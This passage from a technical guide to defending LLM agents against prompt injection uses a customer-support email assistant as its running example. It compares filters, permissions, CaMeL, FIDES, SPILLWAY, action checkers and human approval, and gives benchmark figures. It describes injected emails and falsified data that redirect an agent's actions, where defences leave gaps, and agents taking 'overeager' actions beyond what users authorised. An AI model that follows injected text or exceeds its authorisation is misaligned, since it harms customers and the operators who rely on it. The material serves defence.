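A false alarm does the most harm when the response is to block, because blocking stops the whole task. With a 1% false-alarm rate and three results per email, the support assistant would fail on about 3% of harmless emails. Even when the alarm is real, blocking leaves the customer without an answer they may still need. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with two responses to an alarm, cleaning the text and stopping the task. No attacks succeeded with either, but the share of tasks completed under attack was 92% with cleaning and 55% with stopping.

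Cleaning is therefore a better default, as long as the filter removes only the suspect passage. Even then, the filter can delete text the agent needs. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), most false alarms came from legitimate text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation. Customers' emails are full of requests, so the support assistant would face the same problem. If the filter deletes a request, the assistant may send a reply that ignores it. The framework should log whatever the filter removes and show it to the employee.

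Flagging results for a person to review works only if there are few alarms. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for each attack will soon stop reading them. An alarm can instead trigger a mild automatic response, such as letting the assistant draft a reply to a flagged email but not send it. A false alarm then takes up a few seconds of an employee's time, so the developer can use a more sensitive detector.

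### Attacks that look like ordinary data

Filters look for signs of attempts to control the agent, such as commands, an unexpected format or a sudden change in the agent's next action. A false fact may show none of these signs. If it has the right format and appears where the agent expects such a fact, a classifier has nothing unusual to detect, and a parser passes it on as the data the task needs. The agent then carries out the user's task using false information.

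Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop this kind of attack and that few benchmarks test for it, so low attack success rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence that a defence can stop it. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they designed attacks against AgentSentry. Of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry, and both supplied a false fact that the agent used in its next action. Re-running a step can show that an action depends on a piece of text, but not whether the text is true.

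Even a better detector can't catch a false claim if nothing in the text shows that it is false. Facts the agent relies on have to come from, or agree with, a source the attacker can't change, so code should take the support assistant's reply address from the customer's record.

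## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Resistant models and filters make it less likely that a customer's email will mislead the support assistant, but neither can rule it out. Other defences limit the harm that a successful attack can do. The simplest give the agent less access, while more ambitious designs keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Permissions, sandboxes and call limits

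In its security policy, LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, the model may delete data, whatever the system message says. The policy recommends several ordinary limits:

- credentials that cover only the tables, folders or services the agent needs
- read-only access where the agent has no reason to write
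- a sandbox, such as a container, that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine
- a proxy that controls which outside addresses the agent can contact.

LangChain advises combining these measures because each leaves gaps. A sandbox, for example, can't stop the agent from sending a harmful email through a tool it is allowed to use. A list of approved addresses can fail if an entry is no longer safe, as Salesforce found when one of its approved domains expired.

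The support assistant's database account should be able to read only the fields that replies require. Its mail account should be able to send from the support address but not delete messages or open other mailboxes. Unlike rules in the system message, these limits don't weaken as the context grows.

LangChain also has middleware that caps the number of tool calls. Allowing one `send_reply` per request would stop a single injection from causing sixty replies, though the one reply could still be harmful. LangChain's shell tool middleware gives an agent a persistent command-line session. Its execution policy determines whether commands run directly on the host machine or in isolation, for example in a container. Running them on the host makes sense only if the whole agent already runs inside a sandbox. The support assistant has no use for a shell, so the safest choice is to leave it out.

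### Six design patterns

Permissions can't block a harmful reply while allowing a legitimate one if both use the same tool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) therefore propose restricting how outside text can influence an agent's actions. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

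| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and answers based on the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Changes of plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | Details that don't fit the restricted format |
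| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another, without tools, reads outside text | Decisions that require the planner to see that text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once it has turned it into a query | Anything in the message that the query left out |

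Map-reduce would suit the investigation of faulty products. An isolated model call for each customer report could extract the product, the type of fault and the date, and code could count the results. A malicious customer could falsify their own report but couldn't change how the system handled anyone else's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would only slightly limit an email assistant that works for an inbox's owner, because incoming mail should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. A fixed plan is harder to use for a support desk, where the right action often depends on what the customer wants. Even with a fixed plan, an injection could make the email assistant add sensitive information to a message the user asked it to send.

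### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on data. It has five parts:

1. *The planner* is a model that turns the user's request into a program. It never sees what the tools return.
2. *The interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program line by line.
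3. *The isolated reader* is a second model, which handles outside text wherever the program calls for it. It has no tools.
4. *Labels* on each value record where the data came from and who may see it.
5. *Policies* are rules that the interpreter checks before each tool call.

Information-flow control uses labels and policies to restrict what a program does with data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An integrity label shows whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label shows whether it is secret. More detailed labels list who could have written a piece of data and who may read it.

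When a program combines two values, it also has to combine their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for lists of people:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only someone who may read both values may read the combination, whereas anyone who could have written either one could have influenced it.

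### The email assistant under CaMeL

Suppose the employee again asks for a reply to the newest email. The planner might write this program:

```
email = read_email("newest")
customer = find_customer(email.sender)
draft = reader("Answer this email", email.text, customer.orders)
send_reply(customer.address, draft)
```

The interpreter attaches labels as the program runs. With simplified labels, the main values look like this:

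| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email.text` | The customer | The customer and staff |
| `customer.orders` | The company | The customer and staff |
| `customer.notes` | Staff | Staff |
| `draft` | The customer and the company | The customer and staff |

Before `send_reply` runs, a policy could require that the address come from the customer's record and that the recipient be allowed to read everything used in the draft. This draft passes. If the planner had also given the staff notes to the reader, only staff would be allowed to read the result, and the interpreter would block it from being sent to the customer.

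Suppose the email contains an instruction to look up another customer and include that person's address. The planner never reads the instruction, and the program contains no second lookup. The instruction may affect the reader's output, but the reader can't call `find_customer`. The attacker can still influence the wording of the draft, for example by inserting a promise of a refund. A policy that accepted only trusted text would prevent this, but it would also block every normal reply, since they all depend on what the customer wrote.

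*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee this kind of separation provides as control flow integrity, which means that outside text can't add a tool call, change the order of calls or rewrite the conditions that choose between them. False data can still change a call's arguments or make the program take the wrong branch. Policies are needed to limit those effects, and the protection they provide depends on how well their rules are written.

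The guarantee also assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planner reads both. If the planner misinterprets an honest request and writes the wrong program, the interpreter will still run it as long as the policies allow it.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's published code, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%) and 31% of the tasks under attack. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the harmless tasks (61%) but let a small number of attacks succeed.

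The low completion rate may partly reflect how the researchers adapted CaMeL for the comparison. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo as still high, although it is otherwise critical of CaMeL. The loss of usefulness evidently depends heavily on the model, the policies and the setup, so a developer has to measure it on the agent's own tasks.

### FIDES hides untrusted data step by step

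Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, and tracks a label for everything in the model's context. If a tool returns data that is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policies block many further actions.

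Developers can restrict the isolated model to a short answer, such as yes or no. Suppose the assistant has to handle refund requests differently from other emails. It could ask the isolated model whether an email requests a refund and reveal only the answer to the planner. A malicious email could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't pass the planner a new instruction. The policy has to permit this explicitly, because even a yes or no based on an outsider's email is untrusted data.

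FIDES checks two main policies. Consequential actions may run only if trusted data led to them, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. A stricter version of the first policy also requires the action's arguments to be trusted. Developers can set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data can't flow directly to somewhere an outsider can see. This property doesn't cover what an outsider infers from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent contacts a supplier only when a customer complains, the supplier learns about the complaint even if the message contains no customer data. Preventing such inferences would require blocking so many tool calls that the agent would be of little use.

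In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. Hiding data stopped most of the attacks, and adding the checks stopped the rest. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a developer has to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will appear.

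The next table shows the share of harmless tasks each version completed.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the agent it already has, and on that comparison average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Some of the loss was intentional, since many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model at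 the time, the advantage over the ordinary agent with policies rose to 16 points, so current models may lose less. The tests left out the restricted yes-or-no answers.

### Progent and SPILLWAY check the proposed action

Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given task. Ordinary code enforces the limits by blocking any call outside them, but in Progent's automated mode a model writes the limits and can update them as the agent works. Enforcement stops only the harmful calls that the limits exclude, and a model that has read an injection may write limits that allow such calls.

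Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, concentrate on where an action sends something, such as the recipient of an email or the account that receives a payment. SPILLWAY relies on the way tools structure their results. An email's sender usually has a field of its own, whereas an injected instruction usually sits in free text. The system works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules remove text that looks like an injection before the model reads it.
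2. Code collects addresses, account numbers and similar values from the structured fields of read-only tools.
3. Before an action runs, code checks its destination. The user must have named it, or it must be among the collected values and not also appear in free text. A few fixed rules allow exceptions, such as an address in a document the user told the agent to use.
4. If the check refuses, a local model may reconsider some calls, but never one whose destination was in the removed text.

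If an attacker can write only free text, the basic check refuses every destination that appears in the attacker's text but not in the user's request. Such a destination can get through only if a fixed exception applies or the local model approves it. This guarantee doesn't cover the content of messages to legitimate recipients.

At the support desk, SPILLWAY would therefore allow a reply to an attacker who is also a customer, so the company would still need the code that limits `find_customer` to the sender's own record.

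Lim and colleagues tested both systems on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models. The table gives averages over the models and the four groups of tasks.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0% |

SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack than the undefended agent because it removed text that would have distracted the model. None of the 2,847 attack attempts succeeded, so the true success rate for similar attacks is probably below 0.1%. Some of the removal rules target the exact template that these attacks used, which makes the test easier, but in a separate test on Qwen3 8B, the destination check alone also stopped every attack.

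In other tests, an attack model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 9.6% against Progent. In one of two held-out sets of banking attacks, 1.4% got past SPILLWAY. None of these attacks were adapted to SPILLWAY, so a determined attacker might do better.

SPILLWAY also added less than one model call per task, while Progent added about six to nine on the office and messaging tasks. Lim and colleagues did not run CaMeL, and their results aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES, which used different models. SPILLWAY's small loss of usefulness is impressive, but its guarantee is narrower than CaMeL's or FIDES's.

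### False data in a protected plan

A program can call the right tools and still pay the wrong person. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. The attacker leaves the agent's intended action alone but changes a value it uses, such as a recipient, an amount or a location. The researchers built 144 pairs of tasks on AgentDojo, each with a clean version and one containing false information.

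The table includes two other defences that plan ahead. IPIGuard maps which tool calls depend on which others. DRIFT makes an initial plan and checks later departures from it. In each pair, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Qwen3.6 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% / 90.3% | 57.6% / 81.9% |
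| IPIGuard | 47.9% / 70.8% | 67.4% / 81.9% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% / 86.1% | 37.5% / 79.9% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% / 43.8% | 2.1% / 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% / 82.6% | 5.6% / 73.6% |

IPIGuard and DRIFT let through more than a third of the attacks on both models. CaMeL stopped nearly all of them, which shows that a system can resist false data if its policies restrict where important values come from. But CaMeL completed only about half as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent.

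AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own defence, aims for a better compromise. It first works out from the user's request which sources may determine which values. It then traces each argument back to its source and checks that the source supports the value and is allowed to determine it. In one example, AuthorityFlow won't take a location from a customer review, even if the review states one clearly. It uses a language model for these judgements, so it reduces the risk but can't guarantee protection.

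Their experiments also show why policies are hard to write. When the researchers removed AuthorityFlow's ability to adjust trust to the task, Qwen's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 82.6% to 59.7%, and the attack success rate barely changed. A fixed list of trusted and untrusted sources is too crude, because whether to trust a source depends on what it is used for. At the support desk, the agent should rely on a customer's email to learn what went wrong with an order, but not to decide how much the company owes in compensation.

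Someone has to make these decisions for every tool. FIDES and CaMeL need labels and policies, and SPILLWAY needs a developer to declare which fields and arguments identify people or accounts. Having a model make the decisions, as in Progent's automated mode, saves work but gives attackers another model to mislead. The most useful starting point for the company is a short list of actions that could do serious harm, with a rule for each. For the support assistant, the list contains only `send_reply`.

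### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The main objection to these designs is that they prevent useful work. An agent sometimes learns its next step only from what it reads, as in the password change that needed a code from the user's inbox. A system that blocks every unplanned action can look secure in a test only because the test has few tasks like this.

Li and colleagues make this criticism of AgentDojo. They count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues also count tasks where only the final answer depends on the data, and put over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks in this broader category. By either count, most AgentDojo tasks suit an agent that plans everything first.

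AgentDyn was designed to correct this. All 60 of its tasks require new decisions along the way, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes about seven steps, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
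|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models the researchers tried. Progent completed 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half as many as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. They conclude that safety training is a more practical defence, although MetaSecAlign still followed about one attack in eleven.

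These results are strong evidence against using CaMeL for open-ended work, but weaker evidence against using it for predictable jobs. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that CaMeL's design handles badly. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. A company could instead let a protected agent stop and ask, which would slow it down but not make it useless.

Another reply is that many tasks are more predictable than they look. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step seems to depend entirely on what is on the screen. Their planner writes a program with branches for foreseeable situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo.

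The researchers report that this retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the same 109 tasks, the first attempt succeeded 28% of the time. A person or program would have to recognise the successful attempt, and repeating a task is hardly acceptable if each attempt sends an email. The study also found that a misleading screen could steer the program into the wrong branch. The planner can therefore do useful work without seeing the screen, but with a large loss of performance.

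FIDES, which plans one step at a time, completed a similar share of tasks in this setting but used almost 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with about twice as many for CaMeL. FIDES used so many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

Newer systems restrict actions without fixing the whole plan. *Kairos* (2026) enforces security rules where the agent's actions reach other systems. It reports that on the AgentDyn benchmark, the protected agent completed 51.7% of harmless tasks, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. But under attack, the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defence. SPILLWAY prevented attackers from redirecting any action on AgentDyn, after its developers had declared the roles of the benchmark's tools and added rules for some of the benchmark's applications.

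The objection therefore applies most strongly to systems that fix every step before the agent has read anything. Checking each important action against a narrow rule restricts the agent much less, but it protects against fewer kinds of harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would accept the loss of generality, since they think a company should build a limited agent for each job. This is reasonable advice for a support desk, where most emails need the same few steps, but it is less helpful for a research or coding assistant, which people use because they can't specify the steps themselves.

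### What a developer can build in LangChain

A developer can apply most of the simpler defences without leaving LangChain. Narrow credentials and read-only accounts are set up in the services the agent uses, so they work with any framework. A wrap-style hook around tool calls can compare a recipient with the customer's record and block the call if they differ. A check like SPILLWAY's could also run in that hook, provided it can read the structured data before LangChain turns it into text for the model.

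Several of the design patterns fit LangGraph, because the developer can fix the order of steps in a graph. For the support assistant, the graph could work like this:

1. Code reads the newest email and takes the sender's address from its own field.
2. Code looks up that customer and removes the staff notes.
3. A model without tools drafts a reply from the email and the remaining fields.
4. Code sends the draft to the address on the customer's record.

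This is the same sequence as the CaMeL program above, but the developer writes it once instead of having a model write it for each request. An injected email can't add a lookup or change the recipient. The assistant also can't choose its own steps, so it can't handle the fault investigation unless the developer builds a second graph for it. The context stays short because each run starts with one email and one record.

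The standard `create_agent` loop lacks the separation CaMeL requires, because it shows every tool result to the model that chooses the next action. Adding a second model to read emails doesn't create this separation if the framework puts that model's free-text answer into the main model's context. The main model must instead receive a reference to the answer or a value from a short fixed list.

A developer could build part of FIDES with middleware that stores untrusted results, gives the model their names instead, and substitutes the real values when a tool runs. Keeping labels attached to the data through every tool, summary and saved conversation is harder. If one step drops a label, the policy may treat untrusted text as trusted.

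CaMeL needs its own interpreter, which tracks each value through the program and checks it before a tool call. Google and Microsoft have published research code for CaMeL and FIDES, and Foerster and colleagues built their experiments on both. A LangGraph step could pass a request to such an interpreter, but the security guarantee would apply only to work done inside the interpreter. The ordinary agent could bypass the protection through any tool it could still call directly.

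For the support desk, the fixed graph is a better choice than either research system. It already prevents a stranger's email from affecting which tools run or who receives the reply, and the company can test its few steps thoroughly. It doesn't stop the model from writing a refund promise in a reply to the right customer, so the draft still needs checking before it goes out.

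## Checking each action before it runs

A check just before `send_reply` runs can stop an agent that has followed an injection or lost track of a rule. The checker can be software, usually using another language model, or a person. Software checks add delay and expense and sometimes block legitimate work. People approve almost everything, and the limited evidence suggests that they get worse at checking as the number of requests grows.

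### Does the call serve the user's request?

A permission system asks whether the agent may use a tool at all. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, ask whether a particular call helps with what the user wanted:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from the user's messages and keeps them as a list of goals.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much the call contributes to each goal. If the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that checks which rooms are free scores highly because it is a necessary step.
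3. Code adds up the scores. If the total is zero, Task Shield blocks the call, explains the problem to the agent and reminds it of the user's goals.

Task Shield also scores the agent's written plans and any instructions in tool results, so its test results don't show the effect of checking actions alone.

The method works best when the request is specific. A request like "Answer the newest email" gives the model little to compare a call with, because the right steps depend on the email. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues compare calls only with the user's goals, not with the developer's rules, so the support assistant's rule about addresses would need a separate check.

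### Would the agent make the call without the request?

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. Before each action, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the tool results are harmless, this second run should call no tools. MELON stores any calls the second run makes and compares them with the calls in the real run. If two calls are similar enough, MELON stops the agent before the real call runs.

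AgentSentry also replaces the user's request, but it removes the suspect text and lets the agent continue. MELON ends the whole task, even on a false alarm. It raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably consider these cases real security risks, but the user still doesn't get the work done.

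MELON checks only tool calls, and it compares emails by recipient, ignoring the message. It therefore can't detect a refund promise in a reply to the right customer.

### What caused an unexpected call?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, try to find the passage behind a suspicious action and remove only that. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it expects to use next. This list doesn't restrict the agent, but ActGuard uses it to decide how to audit the next call:

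- *If the tool is not on the list*, ActGuard finds the five passages in earlier tool results that are most relevant to the call. It hides each in turn and measures how much the choice of tool depended on it.
- *If the tool is on the list*, ActGuard looks for the passages that the call's arguments came from, since an expected tool can still have the wrong recipient.

A second model, the verifier, then reads these passages along with the surrounding text. If it finds an injection, ActGuard masks that passage and the agent chooses its action again. Otherwise, the call runs.

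For an unexpected tool, the score for a passage is:

score = log( p(proposed) / p′(proposed) ) − log( p(expected) / p′(expected) )

Here *p* is the probability of choosing a tool with the passage visible and *p′* the probability with it hidden. This version leaves out ActGuard's adjustment for the length of each tool's name. Suppose the support assistant has looked up a customer and should now call `send_reply`, but proposes a second `find_customer`. With one passage of the email visible, the probabilities are 60% for the lookup and 30% for the reply. With it hidden, they are 5% and 90%. The score is log(12) − log(1/3), or about 3.6, and any passage that scores above zero goes to the verifier. A small open model computes the probabilities, so the method also works when the company rents its main model.

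The check on arguments matters most. Removing it raised the attack success rate in one group of tasks from 3% to 24.5%. The choice of verifier affects usefulness more than security. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of tasks with GPT-5-mini as the verifier but only 24% with GPT-4o-mini, because the weaker model removed more harmless text.

### Security, usefulness and cost

The table shows results without and with each check. The Task Shield and MELON rows use versions of the same attack, which was the strongest each team tried. MELON cut the average success rate across four attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%.

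| Check | Agent model and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% | 50.1% → 69.8% |
| MELON | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 51.0% → 1.0% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 54.1% → 32.9% |
| ActGuard | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 33.9% → 0.4% | 67.0% → 68.0% | 36.6% → 59.9% |
| ActGuard | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% |
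| ActGuard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentDyn | 5.4% → 0% | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% |

All three checks stop most attacks, but the last row is the most relevant to a company choosing a current model. Without ActGuard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted all but 30 of the 560 attacks. ActGuard stopped those 30, but the agent completed six fewer of the 60 harmless tasks. If almost all of an agent's work is harmless, the lost tasks could outweigh the added protection unless a successful attack would be very damaging.

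MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the two runs can happen in parallel. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 16.6 seconds per task for MELON with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard's own check, which also re-runs the agent, took about three times as long as an undefended agent.

In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), Task Shield used about 501,000 tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 53,000 for MELON, because each tool call and result triggers additional model calls. ActGuard raised token costs by about a quarter and the time per task from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds. The caption of its cost table names DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the success rates beside the times are GPT-4o-mini's, so it isn't clear which model the times are for.

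A check can save time by using a model only for doubtful calls. ToolFence uses ordinary code to approve calls that match an expected plan and sends the rest to a model. With Qwen3-Max, *ToolFence* (2026) reports 10.3 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for the undefended agent and 81.7 for CaMeL. The support assistant's steps are so regular that code could approve nearly all of its lookups.

### LangChain's auto mode

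LangChain now offers a simpler check in a middleware called auto mode. It is in beta, so its interface may change. The developer lists the tools to check and supplies a decision model. Before each call to a listed tool, this model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user didn't authorise it. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, the middleware blocks the call and returns an error to the agent.

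According to LangChain, a tool runs without any check unless the developer has listed it. This keeps the cost down, but a tool added in a later update will go unchecked unless someone remembers to list it. For the support assistant, `send_reply` belongs on the list, and so does `find_customer` if it can open any customer's record.

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If *H* is the harm from running a bad call and *C* is the cost of blocking a good one, the check should block whenever the probability of a bad call is above:

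threshold = C / (C + H)

If sending a customer's record to a stranger does 99 times as much harm as holding up a legitimate reply, the threshold for blocking a call should be a 1% chance that it is bad. Auto mode would let through a call with a 30% chance of being bad, although the expected harm of allowing it is about 42 times that of blocking it. The best threshold also differs between tools, because a mistaken lookup usually does less damage than a mistaken email. The formula assumes that the decision model's probabilities are accurate, and LangChain's catalogue lists no error rates for them.

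Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. According to its model card, *auto 1b*, a small model that approves or denies tool calls, wrongly approves 4.1% and wrongly denies 3.2% at a threshold of 0.5. The card recommends two thresholds, one for automatic approval and one for automatic denial, with a larger model judging the calls that score between them. At the support desk, an employee could judge those calls instead.

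### The same trade-off in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding tool also has an auto mode, the one that Trajectory Labs tested, and its error rates are public. A fast first stage judges each action that the tool's fixed rules haven't already approved. If this stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
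|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

"Overeager" actions are real cases where the agent went beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting something in its way. There were only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. It is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. That may well be true for a programmer whose work is backed up, but probably not for a company sending out customers' records.

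In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because a vague request seemed to cover it. This is a problem for any check that relies on the user's request, including Task Shield's.

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a tool result therefore can't influence it directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a bad call. But it also can't determine where a value came from. At the support desk, such a classifier's input would include the address in `send_reply` but wouldn't show whether it came from the customer's record or the body of an email. Code can check this by comparing the address with the record.

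### Pausing for a person

LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware pauses the agent when the model proposes a call to a listed tool, before the tool runs. Calls to unlisted tools run immediately. According to LangChain's *human in the loop* guide, the reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or answer directly when the tool's purpose is to ask the user something. The developer chooses which of these responses to allow for each tool.

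The pause can last for hours, so the agent needs a checkpointer to save its state. LangChain's example keeps the state in memory, where a restart would erase it, so a support desk would need a database. The developer also has to protect that database, given the flaws in LangGraph's code for loading saved state.

By default, the agent pauses once per model turn. If the model proposes three replies in one turn, the reviewer gets them in a single request and has to decide on each. The application must return the decisions in the same order as the calls, because a mix-up could approve the wrong email. A developer can instead have the agent pause once per call, and each decision then carries the identifier of its request. For `send_reply`, separate pauses seem safer, since a harmful email is easier to overlook in a batch.

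The middleware doesn't work with the persistent command-line sessions in LangChain's shell tool. This gap matters because system commands are among the actions that most need approval. Until LangChain closes it, a developer can give the agent a few narrow tools instead of a shell, or run the shell in a sandbox where no command can do serious harm.

Editing can also introduce mistakes. LangChain's example of an edit is changing an email's recipient, and a reviewer could easily mistype the address. A check in `wrap_tool_call` runs after the reviewer's decision, so it would catch an edited address that isn't on the customer's record.

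### How carefully people review

LangChain calls human approval "one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions". A careful reviewer can notice things that no rule covers. But approval rates in Claude Code suggest that most people aren't careful when a tool often asks for approval. Users approved 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 93% according to an earlier Anthropic article.

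A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. While each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

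The testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having a person review every command in addition to auto mode would have added little, since the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Even with these limitations, 13.6% is too low for a company to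 count on routine approval to stop an attack.

People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some will have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because it was dangerous, but they must at least have read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

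LangChain's claim is therefore plausible for a few important decisions but doubtful for a steady stream of small ones. Anthropic's testers were catching almost nothing by the 50th prompt, and an employee who had to approve all 60 of the support desk's daily replies would pass that point before the end of the day.

### Two approval screens for the email assistant

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a problem that the screen doesn't show. Suppose the company has not yet added the code that sets the recipient. A customer's email gives a new address and asks for an order history, and the assistant proposes a reply. A basic approval screen shows the tool and its arguments:

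```
Tool:      send_reply
To:        anna.berg@example.com
Message:   Dear Anna, here is the order history you asked for...

[Approve]  [Edit]  [Reject]
```

Nothing here looks wrong. The name matches, the message is polite, and the employee did ask for a reply. To find the problem, the employee would have to open the customer's record and compare the addresses. A second version does this for them:

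```
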